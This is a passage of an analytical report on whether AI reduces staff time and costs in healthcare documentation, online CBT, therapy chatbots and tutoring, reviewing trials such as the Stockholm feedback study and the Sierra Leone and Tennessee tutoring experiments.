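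| Saving | Share of staff time | Years until wage growth cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, average adopter (16 minutes) | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| Clinical notes, AI used in at least half of visits (27 minutes) | 4.4% | 2.3 |
| All clinical documentation | 22% | 13 |
| Lesson planning with ChatGPT in the 2024 trial | 6.6% | 3.5 |
| All lesson planning | 21% | 12 |

These figures leave out the price of the software, which would shorten every period.

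The savings could grow for a while. Only about a third of the adopters in the five-centre study used their AI scribe in half or more of their visits. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, documentation took half a minute less per scheduled hour for each additional 10 percent of visits in which doctors used the tool. If that relationship held throughout, full use would save about 40 minutes in an 8-hour day compared with no use. Aslim and colleagues also found that note-writing time kept falling for several months as doctors got used to the software. Better models should also produce notes that need fewer corrections. But the total savings can't exceed the time doctors now spend on documentation, and the limit is lower if a doctor must still read each note before signing it.

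The University of Wisconsin's health system saved money by using AI to replace human scribes, who had been taking notes remotely for some of its clinicians. After the AI arrived, the number of clinicians with a human scribe fell from 250 to 35 and the cost of the service fell by $4.4 million, according to Afshar and Baumann. But the same limit applies here, because with only 35 clinicians still using human scribes, the health system has already made most of this saving.

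### What happens to prices

In American medicine, AI scribes may be raising prices. Insurers pay more for a visit that the clinic codes as complex, and a fuller note can justify a higher code. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found that doctors who adopted AI scribes billed 5.8 percent more units of work a week but saw only 2.8 percent more patients. About half of the increase came from billing more per visit. The lead author, A Jay Holmgren, said it was unclear how much of the gain came from additional services and how much from changes in coding.

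A Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis described in Fortune (2026) gives a starker example. At some hospitals, the share of maternity admissions coded for anaemia from blood loss rose from 4 to 12.3 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the number of transfusions barely changed. At the hospital system with the steepest rise, auditors found that fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria. The rise coincided with the spread of AI in billing, but that doesn't prove AI caused it. Blue Cross Blue Shield also represents insurers, who have an interest in blaming hospitals.

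Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that six health systems had shifted towards higher-priced codes between 2018 and 2024, but concluded that better documentation was a more likely cause than fraud. Many doctors may previously have billed for less work than they did. The period also began before most AI scribes were in use, and the coding rules changed in 2021.

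Even if every new code is correct, the insurer pays more for the same treatment. Trang (2026) reports that at a January 2026 workshop of insurers, hospitals and investors, both sides privately agreed that AI scribes were increasing coding intensity. Insurers have begun cutting payments in response, which could offset some of the increase. According to McDill (2026), a University of Minnesota study of national Medicare claims, due to finish in December 2026, should help separate the effect of seeing more patients from the effect of higher codes.

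Schools and councils don't bill by the visit, so AI can't raise their prices in this way. But a saving doesn't automatically lower what the public pays. Kingston put its saving towards services that prevent people from needing care later, which may be worth more to residents than a slightly smaller council budget.

Making paperwork cheaper can also increase the amount of it. Many American insurers require a doctor to get approval before giving certain treatments, and each request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute. Providers now use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to assess them. Several people at the January workshop described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges increase the number of messages about a single request. Each message costs less, but the institute found no reduction in the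 system's overall cost.

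## Can AI do the counselling itself?

Cutting paperwork does not change the counsellor's hour with the client, so larger savings depend on AI doing some of the counselling. The best evidence comes from a kind of online therapy in which the therapist writes to the patient. In a Stockholm trial, patients who received messages from AI improved about as much as those who received them from therapists, although the trial was too small to show that the two were equally good. The evidence for chatbots that work without a therapist is weaker. Some have done better than a waiting list, but researchers have rarely compared them with human therapists over a whole course of treatment.

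### Therapy as an online course

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured treatment that teaches people to question the thoughts and change the habits that keep a problem such as anxiety going. In guided internet-based CBT, patients learn these skills from an online course, and a therapist supports them through written messages. *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the Stockholm trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, describes a course of nine weekly modules. The course first explains social anxiety, then teaches patients to test their fears, face the situations they avoid and pay less attention to themselves. A patient who dreads meetings might predict that colleagues will laugh, then speak up once and write down what happened. The therapist reads this homework and replies in 200 to 350 words, once or twice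 a week.

This takes the therapist about 20 minutes per patient per week, according to the paper on the trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). *Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* (Brunner, Støme and Kenter, 2026) found a similar average across 54 studies. Therapists spent an average of 215 minutes on each patient over courses averaging 10.6 weeks, though half the studies reported less than about 147 minutes.

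In a trial of treatment for health anxiety that Brunner and colleagues cite, therapists spent 78 percent less time on online CBT than on face-to-face CBT. Guided online CBT also seems to work as well as face-to-face therapy, according to a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many trials) cited by Hlynsson and colleagues.

Online courses had therefore made some counselling much more productive before AI could write a useful message. A 78 percent cut in staff time would offset about 76 years of wage growth at 2 percent a year. But a cheaper method lowers costs only where health services adopt it, and they have been slow to do so. Norway has tested guided online treatment since the late 1990s but began its national roll-out only in 2025.

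### The Stockholm trial

Hlynsson and colleagues tested whether AI could take over writing the therapist's messages in a treatment course. They randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups for nine weeks. Two groups took the course with feedback from AI, and two with feedback from therapists. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about who was writing and misled the other. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth waited for treatment.

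Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback. Three were licensed psychologists and ten were psychology students in their final term of clinical training. In the AI groups, an OpenAI model (GPT-5.1 after the first weeks) drafted each message using the course manual and the patient's weekly symptom scores, earlier homework and earlier messages. A licensed psychologist read every draft before sending it and changed none.

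Participants rated their own fear, avoidance and physical discomfort on a scale from 0 to 68, where a higher score means worse anxiety. The average starting score was about 40. The table combines the groups that received the same kind of feedback, whatever the researchers had told them about who wrote it.

| Group | People assigned | People who gave a final score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
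| Course with AI feedback | 88 | 48 | 28.2 |
| Course with therapist feedback | 88 | 48 | 24.2 |
| Course without feedback | 44 | 20 | 24.4 |
| Waiting list | 43 | 37 | 40.0 |

The course clearly worked. After statistical adjustment, people who took it, with or without feedback, ended with scores 13.6 points lower than those on the waiting list, a difference of 1.23 standard deviations.

The comparison between AI and therapists is less clear. The table shows a gap of 4 points in the therapists' favour, but it covers only the people who answered the final questionnaire. The main analysis also used the weekly scores of people who later stopped answering, and it put the gap at 1.15 points. (Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), a press release, gives the therapist group's final score as about 26, which is higher than the 24.2 in the paper.)

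The 1.15-point gap is small, but the trial could not measure it precisely. The researchers had decided to count AI feedback as no worse than human feedback if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points. They could not, because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.6 points in AI's favour to 5.9 points in the therapists' favour. A second analysis estimated about a 17 percent probability that AI feedback was worse by more than 3.3 points, and a 4 percent probability that it was better by that much.

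The researchers had planned to recruit 480 people and stopped at 263. With that number, they had only a 50 to 60 percent chance of showing that AI was no worse, even if that was true. They are still collecting follow-up scores, so the trial can't yet show whether the improvement lasts equally long in both groups.

Participants' beliefs about who wrote the feedback made no measurable difference either. Before the trial, 74 percent of the people screened found the treatment more credible when they imagined a human writing the feedback. But participants who were told that AI wrote their feedback improved as much as those who were told a person did, and they rated their relationship with the writer about as highly. Some recipients of AI messages wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well.

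This was a weak test of belief, though, because many participants didn't believe what the researchers told them. At the end, people who had received AI feedback under a therapist's name rated its source at 35 on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). The recruitment material also mentioned AI, which may have put off people who would refuse help from it. One of the researchers, Per Carlbring, has received fees from OpenAI.

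### What the feedback added

The group without feedback did as well as the groups with it. Its average final score was 24.4, against 26.2 for everyone who had feedback from AI or a therapist. If the therapists' messages added nothing to the course, AI could match them just by doing no harm, and we would learn little from the trial about AI's skill as a counsellor.

According to the ISRCTN trial registry, the researchers had expected feedback to improve scores by 0.46 standard deviations, or about 5 points. The trial's confidence interval ran from a benefit of 4.7 points to a disadvantage of 6.6, which narrowly excludes that benefit. But fewer than half of the people without feedback gave a final score. If those who were doing badly were the most likely to drop out, that group's average would look better than it should.

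Earlier research gives more reason to think that support matters. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa et al., 2026) describes self-guided courses as generally less effective than guided ones, with many people failing to keep up the work. A weekly message from someone who has read their homework may give people a reason to do it, even if the advice is unremarkable. AI seems able to do that part of the job, since the same number of people gave a final score in the AI groups as in the therapist groups.

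Which explanation is right affects how much AI can save a clinic. If most patients do equally well without feedback, the clinic can save the therapist's 20 minutes without AI, by sending no messages. AI saves money only on patients who need a reply but don't need it from a person.

### How many patients one therapist could treat

The psychologist's review limits how much time AI drafting can save. Hlynsson and colleagues do not report how long the reviews took. A 350-word message takes less than two minutes to read, but a careful reviewer also has to read the homework it responds to. Suppose reviewing a draft takes 5 minutes and writing a message takes 20. A therapist with 30 hours a week for feedback could then support 360 patients by reviewing drafts, compared with 90 by writing the messages. Without the review, the time needed for feedback would no longer limit the number of patients.

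This greatly overstates the saving, because therapists in online clinics do much more than write messages. Brunner and colleagues asked therapists at an online clinic in Bergen to record their time during a typical week. Only 26 percent of the time they spent on individual patients went on messages, homework and monitoring in the online system. The rest went on work such as diagnostic interviews, records, referrals and talking to other health workers. Most of the 54 studies that Brunner and colleagues reviewed left out nearly all of this other work.

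The last column of the table applies Bergen's division of time to a therapist who starts with 40 patients. It assumes that AI could take over everything therapists do in the online system.

| Who writes the feedback | Patients per therapist, counting only feedback | Patients per therapist, counting all work on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 90 | 40 |
| AI, with a psychologist's review | 360 | 50 |
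| AI, without review | No limit | 54 |

When the therapist's other work is included, AI feedback lets them take 25 percent more patients if the messages are reviewed before they are sent, and 36 percent more if they aren't. If wages grow by 2 percent a year, these savings would offset about 11 years of that growth with review and 15 without it. Removing the review adds only four patients, which is a small gain for sending messages that nobody has read. To raise the caseload much further, a clinic would have to automate the diagnostic interviews and records too.

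The trial can't show that the review is unnecessary, even though the reviewer changed nothing. At one message a week, the 88 people in the AI groups received at most about 800 messages. Even if all 800 were acceptable, the true rate of unacceptable messages could plausibly be about one in 260. At that rate, a health service that sent 100,000 messages a year would send nearly 400 that a psychologist would have stopped or rewritten. The reviewer may also have been lenient.

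Carlbring said in Stockholm University's press release that the trial had not shown that AI could replace psychologists, and that the next question was whether a psychologist who reviews drafts could help more patients. Few therapists seem to work this way so far. *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,077 psychologists and students early in 2026, in which 30.5 percent said they used generative AI at work at least weekly, mostly to look things up.

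### Chatbots without a therapist

A chatbot that treated people by itself could separate the cost of counselling from wages almost completely. In 2025, in the best-known trial of one, Heinz and colleagues gave Therabot to adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot is generative, meaning it composes its own replies instead of choosing from a prepared set. The trial had 210 participants and the treatment lasted a month, according to the review *The Digital Mirror*. Users' symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list, as Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*.

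A waiting list is a useful comparison because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve without treatment. *Anna vs. Judith*, a 2026 trial from the Stockholm group, compared a waiting list with four weeks of daily therapy from one of two AI programs in 102 adults with social anxiety. One program used CBT and the other psychodynamic therapy, which explores the feelings and relationships behind a problem. Users of both programs improved by more than 0.7 standard deviations, but people on the waiting list improved by 0.54, and neither program did significantly better than that by the end of treatment. A month later, only the psychodynamic program did significantly better than the waiting list.

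Even if a chatbot clearly helps people more than a waiting list does, that doesn't show it can do a counsellor's job. People on a waiting list have no exercises to do and little reason to expect to feel better soon, so almost any sensible activity might help more than waiting. The Stockholm course without feedback easily beat the waiting list, though it contained no conversation. Researchers have to compare the chatbot with something like a self-help course to find out whether talking to it helps, and with a counsellor to find out whether it can replace one.

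Pooled evidence suggests that chatbots help a little with depression. The most relevant meta-analysis, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026, covers 20 trials of generative AI. Yesil (2026) summarises it in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*. Two other meta-analyses from 2026 include older kinds of chatbot: *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues) and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues). The table gives their effect sizes, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number means chatbot users had fewer symptoms than the comparison group.

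| Meta-analysis | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review that Yesil summarises | 20 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | – |

An effect of 0.21 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user would end up less depressed than about 58 percent of the comparison group, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Even this small effect is uncertain. When the reviewers used a stricter statistical method, the confidence interval for depression ran from −0.46 to 0.04, which includes zero, or no effect. They judged only two of the 20 trials to be at low risk of bias and 14 to be at high risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months.

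The larger estimates for depression are no more reliable. Yuan and colleagues pooled ten trials, but eight of them tested chatbots that pick from prepared replies, so those eight are a poor guide to what current AI can do. Huang and colleagues found results so varied that a future trial could plausibly show anything from a very large benefit to a moderate harm.

The measured benefit also depends on the comparison group. The meta-analysis *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, on university students, found effects of about 0.4 on both depression and anxiety when the comparison group had little or no support. It found no reliable benefit over other conversational programs, though it had only two such comparisons for each outcome.

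Results may also depend on who uses the chatbot and why. A health chatbot brought no benefit for anxiety or depression around childbirth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*). Newer models may do better, since trials take years and the models they test are usually out of date by publication. But better conversation may not help people much if they stop using the chatbot after a fortnight or never try the exercises.

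### One good session

AI's most impressive results come from studies of single conversations. Limbic, a mental health AI company, developed software that guides a general-purpose language model through the clinical reasoning of a CBT session. Its researchers tested the software in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine. Each of the 227 participants had a live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model or the same model with Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts on a standard scale of CBT skill without knowing which sessions a human had conducted.

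The models with Limbic's software scored higher than the human therapists on every skill, including empathy and structuring the session. They also scored 43 percent higher than the same models without the software. Participants rated the AI with Limbic's software and the human therapists about equally.

The gap between the two kinds of AI suggests that a model can converse fluently and still be a mediocre therapist. Rollwage and colleagues warn that ordinary models can miss emotional cues and even reinforce delusions. Similarly, in the meta-analysis of 20 trials, generative chatbots seemed more empathetic than older, rule-based ones, but users did not form a stronger working relationship with them than with other conversational programs.

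Limbic has a commercial interest in the result, though blind scoring makes it harder for this to affect the ratings. A more basic limitation is that the clinicians were judging technique, and a client may never come back even after an excellent first session. Over several months, a therapist also has to notice that the client has stopped doing the exercises, work out why, and change the plan if the client gets worse. A transcript of one session can't show whether AI would do this well, or whether the client would end up feeling better.

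Rollwage and colleagues looked at outcomes among 8,920 users of the company's app over about ten weeks. Of the users with the most exposure to its clinical software, 52 percent recovered, compared with 33 percent of those with less. But the software is used most during structured exercises, and people who complete more exercises may be more motivated or less ill to begin with. Some users were also seeing a human therapist through NHS Talking Therapies, a British public service, so their recovery can't be credited to the app alone.

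### Months of treatment

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between AI and human therapy over a longer period. The researchers randomly assigned 977 university students to a conversational AI program, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks, and followed them for another three months. Anxiety fell more with AI than with group therapy or the waiting list, both at the end of treatment and at the follow-up. AI users also gained more in well-being and life satisfaction. AI did better than the waiting list on depression, but the researchers do not report that it did better than group therapy.

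This is much stronger evidence for substitution than an improvement over a waiting list would be. The trial was large, the treatment lasted long enough for the novelty to wear off, and the comparison group saw a human therapist. But the result may not extend to individual therapy, where the therapist can attend to one person for the whole session. Group therapy is also cheaper than individual therapy, so replacing it saves less. A 90-minute session with eight people takes about 11 minutes of a therapist's time per person, less than the therapist spends on weekly messages in online CBT.

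No trial described here has compared a chatbot working alone with individual therapy over several months. Such a trial would need many participants, because showing that two treatments are equally good takes more people than showing that one beats a waiting list. The Stockholm researchers calculated that they needed 160 people with AI feedback and 160 with therapist feedback, but got 88 of each.

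The trial would also need a strict definition of "no worse". The Stockholm limit of 3.3 points was 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of generative chatbots on depression. Under that limit, a chatbot could count as no worse than therapists even if patients who were switched to it lost more benefit than chatbots have typically been found to provide.

For now, many people use AI alongside a therapist. In Vernmark and Andersson's survey, 45 percent of respondents had patients or clients who used generative AI for their mental health. Practising with a chatbot between sessions could shorten treatment, but it saves staff time only if patients then need fewer sessions.

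The trials are also least informative about the people who need the most help. The Stockholm researchers excluded anyone with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. If clinics give software to people with milder problems first, therapists will be left with the patients who take the most time. Each therapist would then treat fewer people, even if the clinic as a whole treated more.

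## Can AI do the teaching itself?

AI can already do some tutoring about as well as people do. In a 2026 study, students who spent an hour with an AI tutor improved about as much on exam questions as those who spent it with a human tutor. It is harder for AI to replace teachers in schools, because many children need someone to make them work and all of them need an adult in the room. In some school trials, AI has helped pupils learn more, but their teachers worked as many hours as before.

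### What a teacher does

A teacher explains new material, sets practice and gives feedback on it, gets pupils to make an effort, and supervises them. A conversational AI tutor attempts the first two. It can explain fractions in several ways, make up a new problem and work out where a pupil went wrong. It can also encourage a pupil who is already talking to it, but it can do little about one who isn't paying attention, and it can't keep order among 30 twelve-year-olds.

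How much staff time AI could save depends on the size of the group. An hour's lesson takes 60 minutes of staff time per pupil with a private tutor, but only two minutes in a class of 30. Replacing the private tutor with AI would save the whole hour, while giving every pupil in the class an AI tutor would save no staff time if the teacher stayed in the room. The pupils might learn more, which would raise quality-adjusted productivity, but the school would still pay the same salaries.

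### What human tutoring achieves and costs

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reviews trials in which human tutoring raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. That would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile, a large gain for a school programme. But intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year, and school districts struggle to find enough tutors. Tutoring works because a skilled adult attends to one child at a time, so its cost rises with wages.

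Even without conversational AI, maths software that picks problems at the right level and shows pre-written hints has raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations in most trials. Some programmes alternate this software with human tutoring, and early evidence suggests that they keep most of tutoring's benefit. If pupils spend every other session on the software, each tutor can take twice as many pupils. Schools can therefore save some staff time with this older software, as online therapy courses do for therapists. An AI tutor has to do better than the older software to add to that saving.

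### An hour with a tutor

AI has come closest to replacing a teacher's hour in private tutoring for adults. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people, mostly students, a test modelled on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Each person then spent an hour on a video call with a human tutor, typing to an AI tutor, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test. The AI tutors were general-purpose language models with short instructions, and they planned each lesson from the student's mistakes.

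Scores rose by 6.15 percentage points more with AI than with the videos, or about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did better than AI by only 0.58 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.18 points in favour of human tutors to 1.03 in favour of AI. If the true gap were 2.18 points, AI's benefit over the videos would be about a third smaller than a human tutor's. The overall result met the study's standard for treating AI and human tutors as equivalent, but the result for verbal questions alone did not.

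The researchers priced a human tutor at $75 an hour. The computing for an AI session cost between 7 cents and $21, depending on the model, and students gained about as much from the 7-cent model as from human tutors. No staff member has to attend an AI session, so AI could end cost disease in this kind of tutoring.

The result may not extend to a year of tutoring, since each student had one lesson and took the second test straight afterwards. The researchers also excluded people who made little effort, answered too fast or kept switching browser tabs. This helped them measure how well the AI taught, but it removed the students who are hardest to teach. Their statistics also suggest that a few human tutors taught most of the sessions, so better or worse tutors could have changed the comparison.

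AI has also replaced a university class, though this saves much less time per student. In Kestin, Miller and colleagues' *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), students in a Harvard physics course had one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor, in random order. By Oreopoulos and Low's account, they learned roughly twice as much with the AI, measured by a test straight after the lesson. But the course had 194 students, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), so if one lecturer taught them all together, an hour's class would take only 19 seconds of the lecturer's time per student. The teaching team also had to write the AI's instructions for each lesson, although they could reuse them the following year.

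### How many pupils one tutor could serve

A school might not want AI to tutor children unsupervised. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, which runs a maths practice website, tested AI tutoring supervised by humans with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding, the site opened a text chat with a tutor. In randomly chosen chats, Google's AI drafted the messages and an expert tutor checked each one, revising it if necessary. In the others, the tutor wrote every message. According to Oreopoulos and Low, pupils did at least as well with the AI's drafts.

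How many pupils one tutor could serve this way depends on how long checking takes. Suppose each pupil needs a reply every two minutes. The tutor would take 60 seconds to write a reply or 15 seconds to check a draft, plus another 60 seconds to rewrite the draft if it is bad.

| How the tutor works | Average time per reply | Pupils at once |
|---|---|---|
| Writes every reply | 60 seconds | 2 |
| Reads every draft and rewrites a quarter of them | 30 seconds | 4 |
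| Reads every draft and rewrites none | 15 seconds | 8 |
| Leaves the AI to reply alone | None | No limit |

If these assumptions are roughly right, checking drafts lets a tutor help two to four times as many pupils. That would offset 35 to 70 years of wage growth at 2 percent a year, much more than any saving on paperwork would. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because pupils tend to get stuck at the same time and the tutor has to keep track of every conversation.

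The chats took place during ordinary maths practice at school, so pupils had the tutors in addition to their class teacher. This kind of AI could make tutoring cheaper, but the school would need as many teachers as before.

### Three trials in ordinary classes

Three large trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors within normal teaching, with very different results.

The most successful trial took place in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) randomly assigned 48 maths classes at 12 schools, with 1,763 pupils, either to continue as usual or to use the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Guided Learning mostly asks pupils questions to lead them towards an answer. In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher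 then led a discussion and summed up.

Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The researchers equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure is so high for eight weeks because pupils in poorer countries typically progress by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

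Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The estimated gain was about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average, but only about 0.06 for a pupil who started one below. A tutor that mainly helps strong pupils is a poor replacement for a teacher, who also has to teach weak ones.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In randomly chosen grades, pupils spent these sessions on the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software.

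The pupils with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year. Those who stayed in the sessions throughout the second year gained an estimated 0.14, the figure Khan Academy's founder emphasises in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But pupils gain about as much per hour from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, so Khanmigo may have added nothing.

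Pupils seldom used it. In the second year, 96 percent sent it at least one message, but the typical pupil messaged it only 17 percent of the time when they got something wrong during an exercise. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, and messages such as "idk".

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and their 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. The study randomly assigned half of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites for a term. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. They also participated much less in online discussions,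 quizzes and assignments. Across all courses, their grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The assistant itself can hardly have caused such a large fall, because few students used it. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education researcher Brendan Bartanen points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access used it, and about 40 percent of those had only one session. If only users were affected, their grades would have to have fallen by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent.

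If the difference is real, something else must explain most of it. Perhaps students took an official AI assistant as permission to use other chatbots for their coursework. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance, for example in how strictly they graded or how much work they set online. With only 15 in each group, a few unusual instructors could have had a large effect. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students, though it shows that many students ignore a tutor they don't have to use.

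### Getting pupils to use it

The three trials differed most in how far pupils had to use the AI. In Sierra Leone the teachers built lessons around it, and 69 percent of pupils in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee pupils had to do the exercises but could choose whether to talk to the tutor, and in Maryland everything was optional.

Low use is an old problem with educational software. Researchers call it the "five-percent problem" because only about 5 percent of pupils tend to use a program as its makers recommend (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in two trials of an AI reading tutor in primary schools. Nearly half of the children who were supposed to use it alone never did, even with time set aside, and the rest averaged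 2 to 5 minutes a week. Adding an adult to encourage them raised use by 1 to 4 minutes a week, but their reading didn't improve.

The makers of AI tutors can try to solve this through design. Midway through the Tennessee trial's second year, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise, but pupils did not message it noticeably more. A program called Goblins, which Barshay describes, did better in Arizona. Teachers choose the problems, and pupils can talk aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher in English, Spanish or six other languages. The half of the 6,000 pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils who used it less. But the more frequent users may have been keener on maths, and only 6 percent of pupils used the program for half an hour a week.

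If an AI tutor works only when an adult makes pupils use it, better explanations won't remove the need for the adult. *Teaching with Gemini* calls the teachers' part as essential as Gemini's. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, a field experiment in 83 Indian boarding schools, also found large gains from Khan Academy with closer supervision. Supervision seems to make the software more productive, which would make the two complements rather than substitutes.

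Pupils may lose motivation even when only their teacher uses AI. Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026) describes an early randomised trial in which students found AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. A school that judged AI only by the quality of its worksheets would miss this.

### Giving away the answers

A chatbot that gives pupils the answers can help them finish their homework without learning much. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. Some pupils practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with one designed to guide them without giving away solutions, and some without AI.

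In the results summarised by The Machine Herald (2026), pupils who practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice than those without AI, and pupils with the guided version scored 127 percent higher. In a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The guided version's users scored about the same as those pupils, so the safeguards prevented the harm but the pupils learned no more than they would have without AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 20 studies. Students generally did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work alone.

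The three classroom trials fit this pattern only partly. In Sierra Leone, only 2 percent of Gemini's messages contained a direct solution, and 76 percent contained a guiding question. Maryland's assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to tutoring mode, and only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues found that about 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work. But Khanmigo also withheld answers, and pupils in Tennessee mostly ignored it. A chatbot that only asks questions may put off a pupil who wants to finish the exercise.

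*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a separate experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district, comparing maths practice on the same software with and without AI help. Pupils with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, but they spent longer on each question that came with help and attempted fewer questions in total. An AI tutor can therefore correct misunderstandings while reducing the amount of practice, so better help with mistakes does not necessarily mean that pupils learn more per hour.

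University teachers can get better results by designing the AI for their own courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that such tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the tests were supervised paper exams, where students could not use AI, so they measure learning better than course grades, which can include work done at home. But instructors had to spend extra time at the start designing the tools.

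### What the AI had to beat

An AI tutor looks more effective when it is compared with a weaker alternative. In Sierra Leone the alternative was an ordinary lesson in a system short of qualified teachers, and teachers reported that they had learned new ways to explain familiar topics by using Gemini. In Tennessee the comparison pupils were also in small groups, and 14 of the 18 schools gave at least some of them other maths software. Khanmigo therefore had much less room to improve on the alternative.

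Whether we can learn anything about staff costs from a trial also depends on what it compared AI with. The table shows what AI replaced in each of the main trials.

| Trial | Alternative to AI | Result with AI | Staff time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | One hour with a human tutor | About the same | The tutor's hour |
| Kestin and colleagues | A university class | About twice the gain | The class hour, minus preparation |
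| LearnLM team and Eedi | Tutors writing their own messages | At least as good | Perhaps half or more of the tutor's chat time |
| LearnLM team and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | 0.26 standard deviations better | None |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Usual remedial sessions | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations better | None |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | The same courses without the assistant | 0.37 standard deviations worse | None |

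Only the first three trials are directly relevant to cost disease, and none involved AI taking over a school class. Evidence from schools is still limited. SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review from Stanford University, found 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of AI for pupils took place in American schools.

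### What it would take to save a teacher's hour

Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15 per pupil per year, compared with several thousand dollars for a human tutor, but the $15 excludes the adult running the session. A daily half-hour session with six pupils takes five minutes of staff time per pupil, or 15 hours per pupil over a 180-day school year. The district was already paying for that time and continued to pay for it.

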